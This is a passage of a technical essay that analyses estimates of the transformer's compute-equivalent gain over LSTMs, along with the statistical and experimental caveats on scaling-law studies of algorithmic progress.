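For particular pairs of models, Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement into the part due to scale and the part due to better methods. They used Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. As an invented example, suppose that greater scale alone lowers perplexity from 100 to 50, better methods alone lower it from 100 to 80, and both together lower it to 40. Scale lowers perplexity by 50 points if applied first and by 40 if applied after the methods, which averages 45. The methods lower it by 20 points if applied first and by 10 if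 applied after scale, which averages 15. Scale therefore accounts for 75% of the 60-point improvement and methods for 25%.

Ho and colleagues attribute 82.6% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli's 2018 transformer to having more parameters, none to having more data and 17.9% to using data more efficiently. (The figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%.) The preprint's split is similar, with 79.3% for parameters. Across all the pairs they examined, they put the contribution of scale at 60–95%.

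The 17.9% reflects two years of average efficiency progress rather than the transformer's specific contribution, because the calculation uses the equation without a transformer term. An LSTM from 2018 with as many parameters and as much data as Baevski and Auli's model would have received the same credit. The split therefore shows that the 2018 model was much bigger than the 2016 one, but it does not measure how much of the remaining improvement came from attention. Ho and colleagues describe these values as illustrative.

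### Why a 5.4% lower loss is worth 9.6 times the compute

A 5.4% reduction in loss is modest, but it converts into a large compute-equivalent gain because, in the fitted equation, loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If 9.6 times the compute lowers the loss by 5.4%, loss must be proportional to compute to the power of −0.025. A tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by about 5.5%, and a hundredfold increase by about 11%.

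Controlled experiments on transformers show a much stronger response to N and D. If developers always choose the best combination of N and D for their compute budget, the exponents a and b combine into a single exponent for compute, ab/(a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, which give 0.155. The central exponents in Ho and colleagues' main fit, 0.083 and 0.030, give 0.022, about one seventh as much.

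This illustrative calculation, which is not from any study, assumes a non-transformer with a loss of 3.0 and uses Hoffmann and colleagues' irreducible loss of 1.69 and exponent of 0.154. A loss 5.4% lower is 2.84, which reduces the part above the irreducible loss from 1.31 to 1.15, a factor of 1.14. That takes 1.14^(1/0.154), or about 2.4, times as much compute. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the same reduction in loss is equivalent to 9.6 times as much compute.

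The answer also depends on where on the curve the comparison takes place, because a 5.4% reduction in total loss is a bigger share of what remains when the loss is close to the floor:

| Loss before the reduction | Compute-equivalent gain of a 5.4% reduction |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 2.0 | 16 |

Other published curves give different numbers. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformers and assumed a floor of 1.9, which makes the 5.4% reduction from a loss of 3.0 worth about 5.5-fold. These conversions don't replace the 9.6-fold estimate, because their floors are for web text, and WikiText, with its whole-word vocabulary, would have a different one. They do show that the 5.4% is closer to what Ho and colleagues measured, and that the 9.6-fold estimate depends on a conversion rate for which other methods give different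 values.

Ho and colleagues found smaller exponents than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and concluded that the range of their data was the most likely explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the published scaling laws have similar slopes even though their exponents differ. The curves diverge below and above that range. This is a good reason to doubt that the data can be used to distinguish a small exponent from a large one. The conversion at 10^25 FLOP is also above that range, where the choice of exponent matters most.

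Ho and colleagues also considered the missing floor as an explanation. When an equation without a floor is fitted to a curve that flattens, the fitted exponent is smaller. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve at a loss of 3.0, total loss falls locally as if the exponent were 0.067 rather than 0.154, because more than half of the loss cannot be removed. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight, since adding a floor to the equation left their exponents almost unchanged. But their fitted floor was 0.000 nats for WikiText-103 and negative for WikiText-2, neither of which is possible for real text. The check amounted to fitting the same equation again, so the missing floor remains a plausible part of the explanation.

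### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives another reason the exponent might be wrong. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that the quality of a team's methods depends only on the date. Whitfill finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that university researchers and the AI companies Anthropic and xAI all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Some teams have better methods than the date predicts, and the data don't include this difference.

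Hidden quality would do no harm if it were unrelated to how much compute and data a team uses. But teams choose their budgets, and they probably choose them after seeing in small experiments how good their methods are. An increase in data then comes with a change in hidden quality, and the fit gives the credit or blame for both to data. The direction of the error depends on how teams choose:

- If the teams with the best methods also use the most data, the fit credits data with some of the effect of their methods. The exponent b comes out too large, and the estimated rate of progress, which divides by b, comes out too small.
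- If teams with better methods use less data because they can lead the field without it, large datasets go with weaker methods. The fit then finds that data helps less than it does, b comes out too small, and progress looks faster than it was.

Whitfill proves the result for a simplified equation that has no floor and only the data term. The estimated rate of progress is too low if data and hidden quality are positively correlated, and too high if they are negatively correlated. The proof assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data helps, that progress is positive and that the correlation is not too strongly negative. Whitfill does not claim to know which case applies, since there are plausible arguments for both.

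Whitfill argues that progress is overstated because the preprint's exponent b is 0.04, while experiments that kept the algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data and the size of the model give about 0.37. Selection cannot affect such experiments. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by b, so his first estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstate it by a factor of about nine.

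The factor is sensitive to the values used to calculate it. Whitfill also attributes the 0.37 to Hoffmann and colleagues, but they reported 0.285. The higher value comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting procedure had stopped too early. The factor would be seven with 0.285, and twelve with the NeurIPS version's b of 0.030 and the corrected 0.366.

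The factor of nine applies to a yearly growth rate, and growth compounds. Gundlach and colleagues report that the correction may reduce estimated progress "by about an order of magnitude", but this does not mean that 22,000 would become 2,200. If the rate were nine times lower in every year, the total over nine years would be the ninth root of 22,000, which is about 3. Threefold progress in nine years is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, including the tests in which Ho and colleagues found that later models matched earlier ones with a fraction of the compute. Selection can therefore hardly account for the entire gap in exponents.

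Whitfill's simulation supports that reading. He took the real dataset sizes and publication years from Ho and colleagues' data, set b to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, and generated artificial losses with varying correlations between data and hidden quality. He then estimated the rate from these losses, 1,000 times for each correlation. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. So even a fairly strong tendency for better teams to use less data only roughly doubled the estimate, far less than a factor of nine.

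He warns against taking the sizes of these errors too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality varies between teams, which he had to assume. He also notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for cases in which something unrelated to a team's methods determined its compute.

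The same argument applies to the transformer's gain, though Whitfill does not make it there. The conversion from 5.4% to 9.6 uses the same exponents, so if b is too small, the gain is too large. Selection could also affect the 5.4%, because teams that adopted the transformer early may have been better at training networks in general. The estimated effect of the architecture would then include some of the effect of their skill.

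Whitfill's criticism applies to nearly every estimate of algorithmic progress from published models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces perplexity with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. Its estimates of progress are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was an artefact of WikiText. However, the developers of the models it covers also chose their own compute budgets, so the agreement does not address his criticism.

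### Context length, tokenization and data quality

No equation could correct for differences in how teams tested their models, and a transformer effect of 5.4% is small enough for those differences to matter. At a loss of 4.0, that effect corresponds to about 19% lower perplexity, and Ho and colleagues list several testing differences that change perplexity by 10% or more.

Context length is the number of earlier tokens that a model can use for a prediction. Longer contexts reduce loss, and context lengths grew over the period. Ho and colleagues use two published relations between context length and loss to estimate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Their transformer estimate does not control for context length. They expect that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context would show a larger gain for transformers, since recurrent networks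 make poorer use of distant text. If the transformers in the collection also had longer contexts than the LSTMs, part of the 5.4% comes from the extra text. Some researchers would count that part as an advantage of the transformer, because the architecture made the extra text useful.

Tokenization also changed around the time transformers took over. Early language models usually predicted whole words, while GPT and its successors predict pieces of words, which are easier to guess one at a time. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching to word pieces alone lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. At a loss of 4.0, that is a 9% lower loss, more than the entire transformer effect. They expect the change to exaggerate progress from around the time of GPT onwards. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the doubling time moved only from 6.1 to 5.5 months, perhaps because most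 models on a given test use similar vocabularies. This suggests that tokenization did not greatly distort the overall rate of progress. They report no such check for the transformer term, which is more likely to be distorted because the models that switched to word pieces were largely transformers.

The last problem is that the equation counts training tokens without regard to their quality, so better text looks like a better algorithm. Early teams trained on the small training set that comes with each test. Later teams trained on large collections of web text, some of which include Wikipedia, the source of the WikiText tests. In one reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training set, without changing its size, lowered the perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. This reduced the loss by 19%, more than three times the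 transformer effect, with the same architecture.

Ho and colleagues grouped their models by training data. About 85% were trained on the benchmark's training set but not its test set, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on both. Fitting only the first group gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to the main result. Ho and colleagues did not repeat the transformer estimate for that group.

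## Early side-by-side training of LSTMs and transformers

When one team trains both networks on the same text, with the same tokens and context length, most of the differences that make published results hard to compare disappear. Several teams ran such experiments between 2017 and 2022, on LSTMs and transformers or on other architectures. They mostly wanted to know how quickly each kind of network improves with scale, and none reported a compute-equivalent gain for language.

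### Early and late tokens

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers on WebText2, a dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both kinds of model read passages of 1,024 tokens, and the LSTMs matched the transformers' performance only on the early tokens of each passage.

The LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain this. An LSTM layer of width 1,024 passes 2,048 numbers from each token to the next, however long the passage. A transformer layer of the same width keeps a key and a value for every token, which comes to about 2 million numbers by the thousandth token.

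The LSTM therefore has to let old content fade. A gate controls how much of each entry survives from one token to the next. If the gate averages 0.99 per token, 90% of the entry is left after ten tokens and 0.7% after 500. The network can keep an entry intact by holding its gate at 1, but that leaves one fewer entry for everything else.

Kaplan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that their transformers kept benefiting from earlier text. The loss on a token fell roughly as a power of its position in the passage, and it fell faster in larger models.

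The tie between LSTMs and transformers on early tokens is weaker evidence that they are equally capable than it seems. Modest-sized transformers trained on eight-token passages could beat the largest transformers trained on 1,024-token passages at predicting the first few tokens, because they used all their capacity on short passages. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text may likewise be concentrating its capacity on nearby text.

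The LSTM's disadvantage grows later in a passage, so the transformer's gain depends on the length of the test passages. In a hypothetical example, the two networks have equal loss for the first 100 tokens, and the LSTM's loss is 0.3 higher after that. The average difference in loss is 0.15 over 200-token passages and 0.27 over 1,024-token passages. If the transformer's loss is 1.3 above the irreducible loss and both networks have a scaling exponent of 0.1, the compute-equivalent gain is about 3 in the short test and 6.6 in the long one.

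### From parameters to compute

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss of both networks against the number of parameters, so their chart does not directly give a compute-equivalent gain. An LSTM uses each weight once per token, as a transformer does, so the estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token holds roughly for both. Total training compute also depends on how many tokens each network processed. A standard run in the paper had 250,000 steps of 512 passages each, or 131 billion tokens, about six passes through the data.

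The harder problem is that these runs came close to convergence, which takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss. For transformers, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a larger model stopped at 10% above its final loss needs 65% less compute to reach the same loss than a smaller one stopped at 2% above. The best stopping point for LSTMs could be different. Measuring the gain would require training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes for many lengths of time, finding the lowest loss each architecture reaches at each compute budget, and comparing the budgets at which they reach the same loss.

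Comparing models at equal compute instead of equal parameter count can also reverse their ranking. Kaplan and colleagues tested recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times to each token. These performed slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse at equal compute.

### Speech models

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, plotted loss against compute for LSTMs and transformers, but on speech rather than text. They worked at Amazon Alexa and used 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries from people's homes. The networks receive 100 frames of sound a second, each a list of 64 numbers. At every frame, the network has to reconstruct that frame and predict the next nine, and the loss is the sum of the absolute errors.

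The two kinds of model differ only in their middle layers, which are either LSTM or transformer layers. Droppo and Elibol gave each kind the shape that had worked best for it in preliminary tests. They stopped every run after 300,000 updates, less than one pass through the data, and fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to the best results at each amount of compute.

The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fit both architectures. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so doubling the compute cuts the loss above 0.306 by 10.9% for an LSTM and 12.7% for a transformer. But the LSTMs were better at small sizes.

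By the gain formulas for two power laws, these exponents mean that the transformer's gain grows with compute. If C is the LSTM's training compute, the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.167/0.197), or C^0.152, so 100 times more compute doubles it. If C is the transformer's training compute, the gain grows as C^0.180, so 100 times more compute multiplies it by 2.3.

The size of the gain depends on the height of each curve as well as the exponents, and the paper's text gives no constants for the heights. The gain is 1 at the compute level where the curves cross, about 2 when the LSTM's budget is 100 times that level, and about 4 when it is 10,000 times that level. Droppo and Elibol wrote that the transformer would "eventually" be more efficient if the trends continued, so the gain within their experiments was probably not far from 1.

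The paper gives no margin of error for the two exponents, which differ by only 0.030. The exponents also depend on the estimate of the irreducible loss, which was 0.316 in the paper's separate fits to fully trained transformers. The task probably also favoured LSTMs, because predicting the next tenth of a second of sound depends mostly on the last few frames, whereas predicting a word may depend on a name from several paragraphs earlier.

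### Does architecture change the exponent?

The transformer's gain grows with compute only if the two architectures have different exponents. Two other studies found that architecture made little difference to the exponent, but neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer, and both measured how loss falls with more data rather than compute.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained two kinds of word-level language model on up to 40% of a billion-word dataset: LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which process each token through several layers before moving to the next. Loss scaled as the amount of data to the power −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the highway networks. In speech recognition,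 two quite different models had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. They concluded that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. But all their language models were recurrent, so the study provided no evidence about the transformer, which appeared the same year.

Equal exponents for data also don't guarantee equal exponents for compute. If loss falls as D^(−b) and the best model size grows as D^g, where D is the amount of data, then compute grows as D^(1+g), because it is proportional to size times data. Loss therefore falls as compute to the power −b/(1+g). In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs shared an exponent b of about 0.066, but the best size grew with g = 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four. If each model makes the same number of passes through its data, the exponents for compute are 0.039 and 0.037. The two-layer network's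 compute advantage would then grow by about a quarter with every hundredfold increase in compute.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to the comparison that matters. They trained English-to-German translation systems of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was an ordinary transformer, one was a transformer without a separate encoder, and one was a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. They fitted all three with the equation

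loss = A × (1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited size of the model. A single exponent p of 0.285 suited all three systems, and a smaller test on Chinese-to-English translation also supported a common exponent. From this they concluded that extra data can compensate for a slightly worse architecture, by a factor that stays the same at every loss.

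When data is scarce, the hybrid needs only about 8% more data than the ordinary transformer to reach the same loss (its A is 2.011, against 1.969). Its K is also larger, at 0.078 against 0.057, and with unlimited data its fitted loss levels off at 0.97, against 0.87 for the transformer. The LSTM decoder therefore made the hybrid only slightly worse when data was the limit, but considerably worse when model size was. Developers spend extra compute on both size and data, so a compute-equivalent gain would include both effects.

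The experiment was also an easy test for the LSTM, because the hybrid's encoder was a transformer and the sentences were probably short. Sentences in a standard translation test that Hestness and colleagues used average about 25 tokens. Bansal and colleagues caution that the common exponent might not hold for very different architectures.

They also could not have detected a small difference in exponents. Repeated runs differed in loss by up to 2%, and in their simulation, noise of that size gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two such exponents would have a standard deviation of about 0.028. Droppo and Elibol's LSTM exponent is 15% below their transformer exponent. A 15% reduction from 0.285 would be a difference of 0.043, or about one and a half standard deviations. If the speech exponents were equally noisy, their difference of 0.030 would be about one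 standard deviation. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither is precise enough to show whether the exponents differ.

### Ten architectures at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found larger differences. They trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps. The models used ten architectures, none of them an LSTM. Most were transformer variants, and the rest were convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned mixing of tokens that is the same for every input.

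The closest relative of an LSTM was probably Performer, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention. Instead of comparing a token with every earlier one, it can keep a running summary of fixed size, so it shares the LSTM's main constraint. The following losses are for the plain transformer, Performer and lightweight convolutions, a network in which each token sees only its neighbours at each layer:

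| Size | Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.75 | not tested |

At the smallest size, the convolutional network nearly ties with the transformer at the same compute. At the largest, it reaches a loss of 1.75, which the transformer reached with about a seventh of the compute per step. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over convolutions rose from about 1 at the smallest size to about 7 at the largest. Part of that rise may come from a badly chosen shape for the XL convolutional model, which barely improved on one that took about half the compute.

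Loss may understate the difference. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the XL transformer scored 81.5 on the SuperGLUE benchmark and the XL convolutional model scored 64.1. The tiny transformer scored 56.9 and the tiny convolutional model 51.3.

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and found that the plain transformer improved most steeply with compute, with a slope of 0.54. These slopes are on a different scale from the exponents in the other studies. Most variants that kept the transformer's attention had slopes between 0.43 and 0.50. The exceptions were Switch Transformer (0.23), which sends each token through one of many feed-forward networks, and ALBERT (0.08), which reuses the same parameters in every layer. Among the networks that removed or drastically changed attention, lightweight convolutions and MLP-Mixer had slopes of 0.32,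 and Performer had 0.25. Some variants beat the plain transformer at particular sizes, so the best architecture depended on the amount of compute available.

This pattern may reconcile the studies. The exponent barely changed when Hestness and colleagues swapped one recurrent network for another, or when Bansal and colleagues replaced only the decoder. In Tay and colleagues' tests, the networks that removed or drastically changed attention all improved much more slowly than the plain transformer. Replacing a transformer with an LSTM also removes attention, so it might have a similar effect, but Tay and colleagues' experiments support this only by analogy.

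### The evidence by 2024

By 2024 there was good evidence that transformers predicted long passages of text better than LSTMs, and that the advantage came from the later tokens. LSTMs could match transformers on short passages and, at least in speech, do better at small scale. It was less certain whether the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute, because the only direct measurement was for speech and relied on a small difference in exponents.

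Researchers had not agreed on how much compute the transformer saved in language modelling. Estimates from translation scores and published models ranged from a factor of about 7 to 61, and all of them compared systems that differed in more than architecture. Measuring the saving directly required training well-tuned LSTMs and transformers on the same large body of text over a wide range of compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues ran that experiment in 2025, with an LSTM meant to reflect the best practice from before the transformer.

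## Scaling experiments that measure the gain as compute grows

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, fitted a curve to the results of each, and extrapolated the curves to the training compute of much larger models. The transformers improved faster as compute grew. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs was about 8 at the small end of the experiments, and the extrapolation gives a gain in the hundreds or thousands at 2023 levels of training compute.

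The first version of the study appeared in November 2025. A later revision changed the fits, which slightly raised the gains at small scale but cut the gain at 2023 compute budgets from 725 to 352. The total for all algorithmic progress up to 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360. When Gundlach and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2026, the abstract still gave the older total.

### Three kinds of network

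The first kind is a "modern" transformer with the features that became standard after 2017. The second, which Gundlach and colleagues call the "Retro" transformer, resembles the 2017 original. It uses older versions of the activation function in the feed-forward part, the method of marking word order, the type and placement of normalization, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Training both kinds lets them separate the effect of dropping recurrence from the effect of later refinements.

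The third kind is a plain single-layer LSTM. Most of its settings come from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), in which Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed that carefully tuned LSTMs could beat newer designs. Gundlach and colleagues left out later LSTM variants.

The trained models of each kind range in width from 32 to 256. The transformers have one layer for every 16 units of width, so they grow from 2 to 16 layers and from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM has one layer at every width and grows from 1.6 million to 11.2 million parameters.

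Gundlach and colleagues trained all the models on C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages, in batches of 64 passages of 128 tokens each. Every model used the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces. The team trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for transformers, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can determine the result of such a comparison. For each kind of network, the researchers tried five learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 at four or more sizes, searched more finely around the best ones, and fitted a trend to predict the best rate at every width. They tuned the LSTM as much as the transformers.

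### From training runs to exponents

Each run traces a curve of loss against compute. The lowest losses that a kind of network reached at each compute budget form its frontier. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the frontier to get the adjusted loss, then fitted a power law, A·C^(−α), to the points above 10^16 FLOP.

| Network | Exponent α | Coefficient A | Fall in adjusted loss for 10 times the compute |
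|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 19% |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 14% |

The two transformers' exponents differ little, so four changes that researchers made after 2017 hardly affected how fast the network improves with compute. Replacing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, also made little difference to the exponent. The modern transformer's exponent differs from the LSTM's by 0.026, about six times the gap between the two transformers. The LSTM's exponent is 28% below the modern transformer's, compared with 15% in Droppo and Elibol's speech models.

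The transformer's exponent agrees with earlier work on similar data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same vocabulary. Other set-ups give very different values. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent is 0.154, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports 0.212 for a two-layer transformer that reads 100 tokens at a time. Exponents from different studies therefore can't be compared, and evidence that the transformer's curve is steeper has to come from networks trained side by side.

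The irreducible loss is harder to estimate, because even the best of these small models had a loss almost two nats above it. Gundlach and colleagues fitted it within bounds of 1.3 and 2.2 and got about 1.9 for all three kinds of network, which is within the range earlier studies found for web text. But those studies mostly used longer passages. The models in this experiment saw at most 127 earlier tokens, which gave them less context for prediction, so the true irreducible loss here may be higher.

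### Gains at the scale of the experiments

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. These correspond to total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, or perplexities of about 200 and 80, so all these models were weak. On the fitted curves, the transformer needs about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP to reach the first loss and about 3.4 × 10^16 to reach the second. The gain therefore grew almost fourfold while the transformer's compute grew 27-fold.

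The figure of 29 may involve some extrapolation. On its fitted curve, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach an adjusted loss of 2.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which describes the first version of the experiments, puts all the LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP. If the revision used runs of the same size, the LSTM's compute at that loss was estimated by extending its curve about tenfold beyond the data. The figure of 7.9 does not have this problem, because the LSTM reaches an adjusted loss of 3.4 with less than 10^16 FLOP.

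### The gain at 2023 budgets, calculated both ways

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget of a leading model in 2023, from a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to notable AI systems. The published fits are enough to calculate the gain at that budget, but the gain depends on whether the transformer or the LSTM has the budget.

An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has an adjusted loss of 39.7 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.067), or 1.31. The modern transformer reaches the same adjusted loss with (86.2/1.31)^(1/0.093) FLOP, about 3.6 × 10^19, which is about 365 times less compute.

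If the transformer gets the budget instead, its adjusted loss is 86.2 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.093), or 0.757. To match that, the LSTM needs (39.7/0.757)^(1/0.067) FLOP, about 4.7 × 10^25, so the gain is about 3,600.

These numbers and all those in the next table are calculated from the published fits; Gundlach and colleagues do not report them. The 2017 budget of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP is extrapolated back from 2023 at the growth rate they use, 4.2-fold a year.

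| Transformer compared with the LSTM | Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 2.4 × 10^18 (2017) | 33 | 130 |
| Modern | 1.3 × 10^22 (2023) | 365 | 3,600 |
| Older-style | 2.4 × 10^18 (2017) | 28 | 83 |
| Older-style | 1.3 × 10^22 (2023) | 234 | 1,400 |

The larger gains are also sensitive to rounding. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.0665 or 0.0675, both of which round to about 0.067, the gain of 3,600 would become 5,600 or 2,300.

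### Which budget the published gains hold fixed

Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. The 352 is close to the 365 in the table but doesn't confirm it, because the two numbers measure different things.

The published gains are for a switch from the LSTM to what Gundlach and colleagues call a "Kaplan" transformer, an older-style transformer whose compute is divided between model size and training text as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. That division made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022, a separate improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimate at a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. Multiplying the published gain of 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300 for the whole switch from an LSTM to a well-proportioned older-style transformer. The fits give 234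 for the same switch if the LSTM has the budget and 1,400 if the transformer has it.

The 2017 figure supports the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues' correction formula gives a factor of almost exactly 1 at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so the 77 can be compared directly with the table's 28 and 83. The published totals therefore appear to be calculated with the transformer's budget fixed, although the paper's formal definition fixes the older method's budget.

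Which gains to use depends on the question. A laboratory in 2023 would need the smaller gains to work out how much compute a transformer would have saved on an existing LSTM run. It would need the larger ones to estimate how large an LSTM would have to be to match a 2023 transformer, and training that LSTM would take more compute than any model had received by then.

### How far the curves extend beyond the data

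The transformer runs in the first version reached about 10^18 FLOP, so a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP lies about four orders of magnitude beyond the data. An LSTM with the same budget lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. The extrapolation is much longer when the LSTM has to match the loss of a transformer with that budget. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the older-style transformer and 4.7 × 10^25 to match the modern one, both more than eight orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM run.

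The LSTM's curve is also fitted to a narrow range of compute. If the fit starts at 10^16 FLOP and the runs end below 10^17, the exponent of 0.067 is estimated from less than one order of magnitude, over which the adjusted loss falls by at most 14%.

In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho, the first author of the statistical study of 231 language models, calls extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. He also points out that the dependence on scale might change with scale. A power law fitted to models with a few million parameters may not hold for models with billions. The experiments ran on eight V100 graphics chips, and after speaking with Gundlach, Ho had the impression that a shortage of compute kept them small. Even so, Ho thinks the results give real support to the idea that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few innovations, and he would like to see the same experiment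 at a larger scale.

### What a small error in the exponent does

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total of 3,360 depends on the gap between the exponents. They widened and narrowed the gap by 25%. When they kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty. Changing the exponent while holding the coefficient A fixed also moves the curve where there are measurements. A change of 0.0065, a quarter of the gap, shifts the adjusted loss at 10^16 FLOP by about 27%, and the new curve would miss the data by a wide margin. Anchoring the curve at 10^16 FLOP avoids this, so the range from 485 to 35,860 is more informative.

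The published fits approximately reproduce both ranges if the LSTM's exponent changes and the transformer's budget stays fixed. Lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0605, with the anchor, multiplies the gain by about 11, close to the 10.7-fold rise in the published total. With the LSTM's budget fixed, the same change would multiply the gain by 2.7. This is further evidence that the published totals were calculated with the transformer's budget fixed, which is the calculation more sensitive to the LSTM's exponent.

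An error of 0.0065 in the LSTM's exponent would be easy to make. Over one order of magnitude of compute, it corresponds to an error of about 1.5%, or roughly 0.04 nats, in the LSTM's adjusted loss at one end of the range. A slightly poor learning rate at the largest size could cause that. The revision cut the gain from 725 to 352, and with the curve anchored at 10^16 FLOP, a change of about 0.002 in the LSTM's exponent is enough to produce that drop.

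The choice of irreducible loss matters less. One can check this by taking two points on each fitted curve, within the range of the experiments, and refitting the power laws with a different irreducible loss. The gain of 3,600 becomes about 2,600 with Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 1.69, and about 4,400 with 2.01, the highest of the earlier fits that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Much of the effect cancels because both exponents move in the same direction when the irreducible loss changes.

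### Comparison with results at larger scale

Translation systems used more compute than any of these LSTMs, so they offer a rough check on the extended curves. The base transformer had used about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP when it matched Seq2Seq, the LSTM translation system of 2014. At that compute, the fits predict a gain of 55 for the older-style transformer, close to Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 61. The big transformer had used about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP when it matched GNMT, Google's recurrent system of 2016. At that compute, the fits predict a gain of about 150, far above the estimate of 9 from the published results.

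Attention could explain the mismatch, because GNMT already used it and Seq2Seq, like a plain LSTM language model, did not. The extended curve may therefore be about right for plain LSTMs but far too high for the best recurrent systems of the time. This check is loose because it compares BLEU scores on single sentences with loss on web text, and a different estimate of Seq2Seq's compute would remove the agreement with that model.

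In their preprint, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at a factor of about 7, using a statistical method that holds the LSTM's compute budget fixed. On the same basis, Gundlach and colleagues' fits give a gain in the hundreds at 2023 budgets. Most of the difference arises because Ho and colleagues' model gives both architectures the same exponents, which keeps the gain nearly constant as compute grows. Near the bottom of their compute range, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

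### Whether the LSTM had its best chance

A weak LSTM baseline inflates the transformer's measured gain at every scale. If the baseline falls further short of a well-tuned LSTM as it grows, it also inflates the gap between the two architectures' scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. The field needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a similar effort for LSTMs would be too expensive at large sizes.

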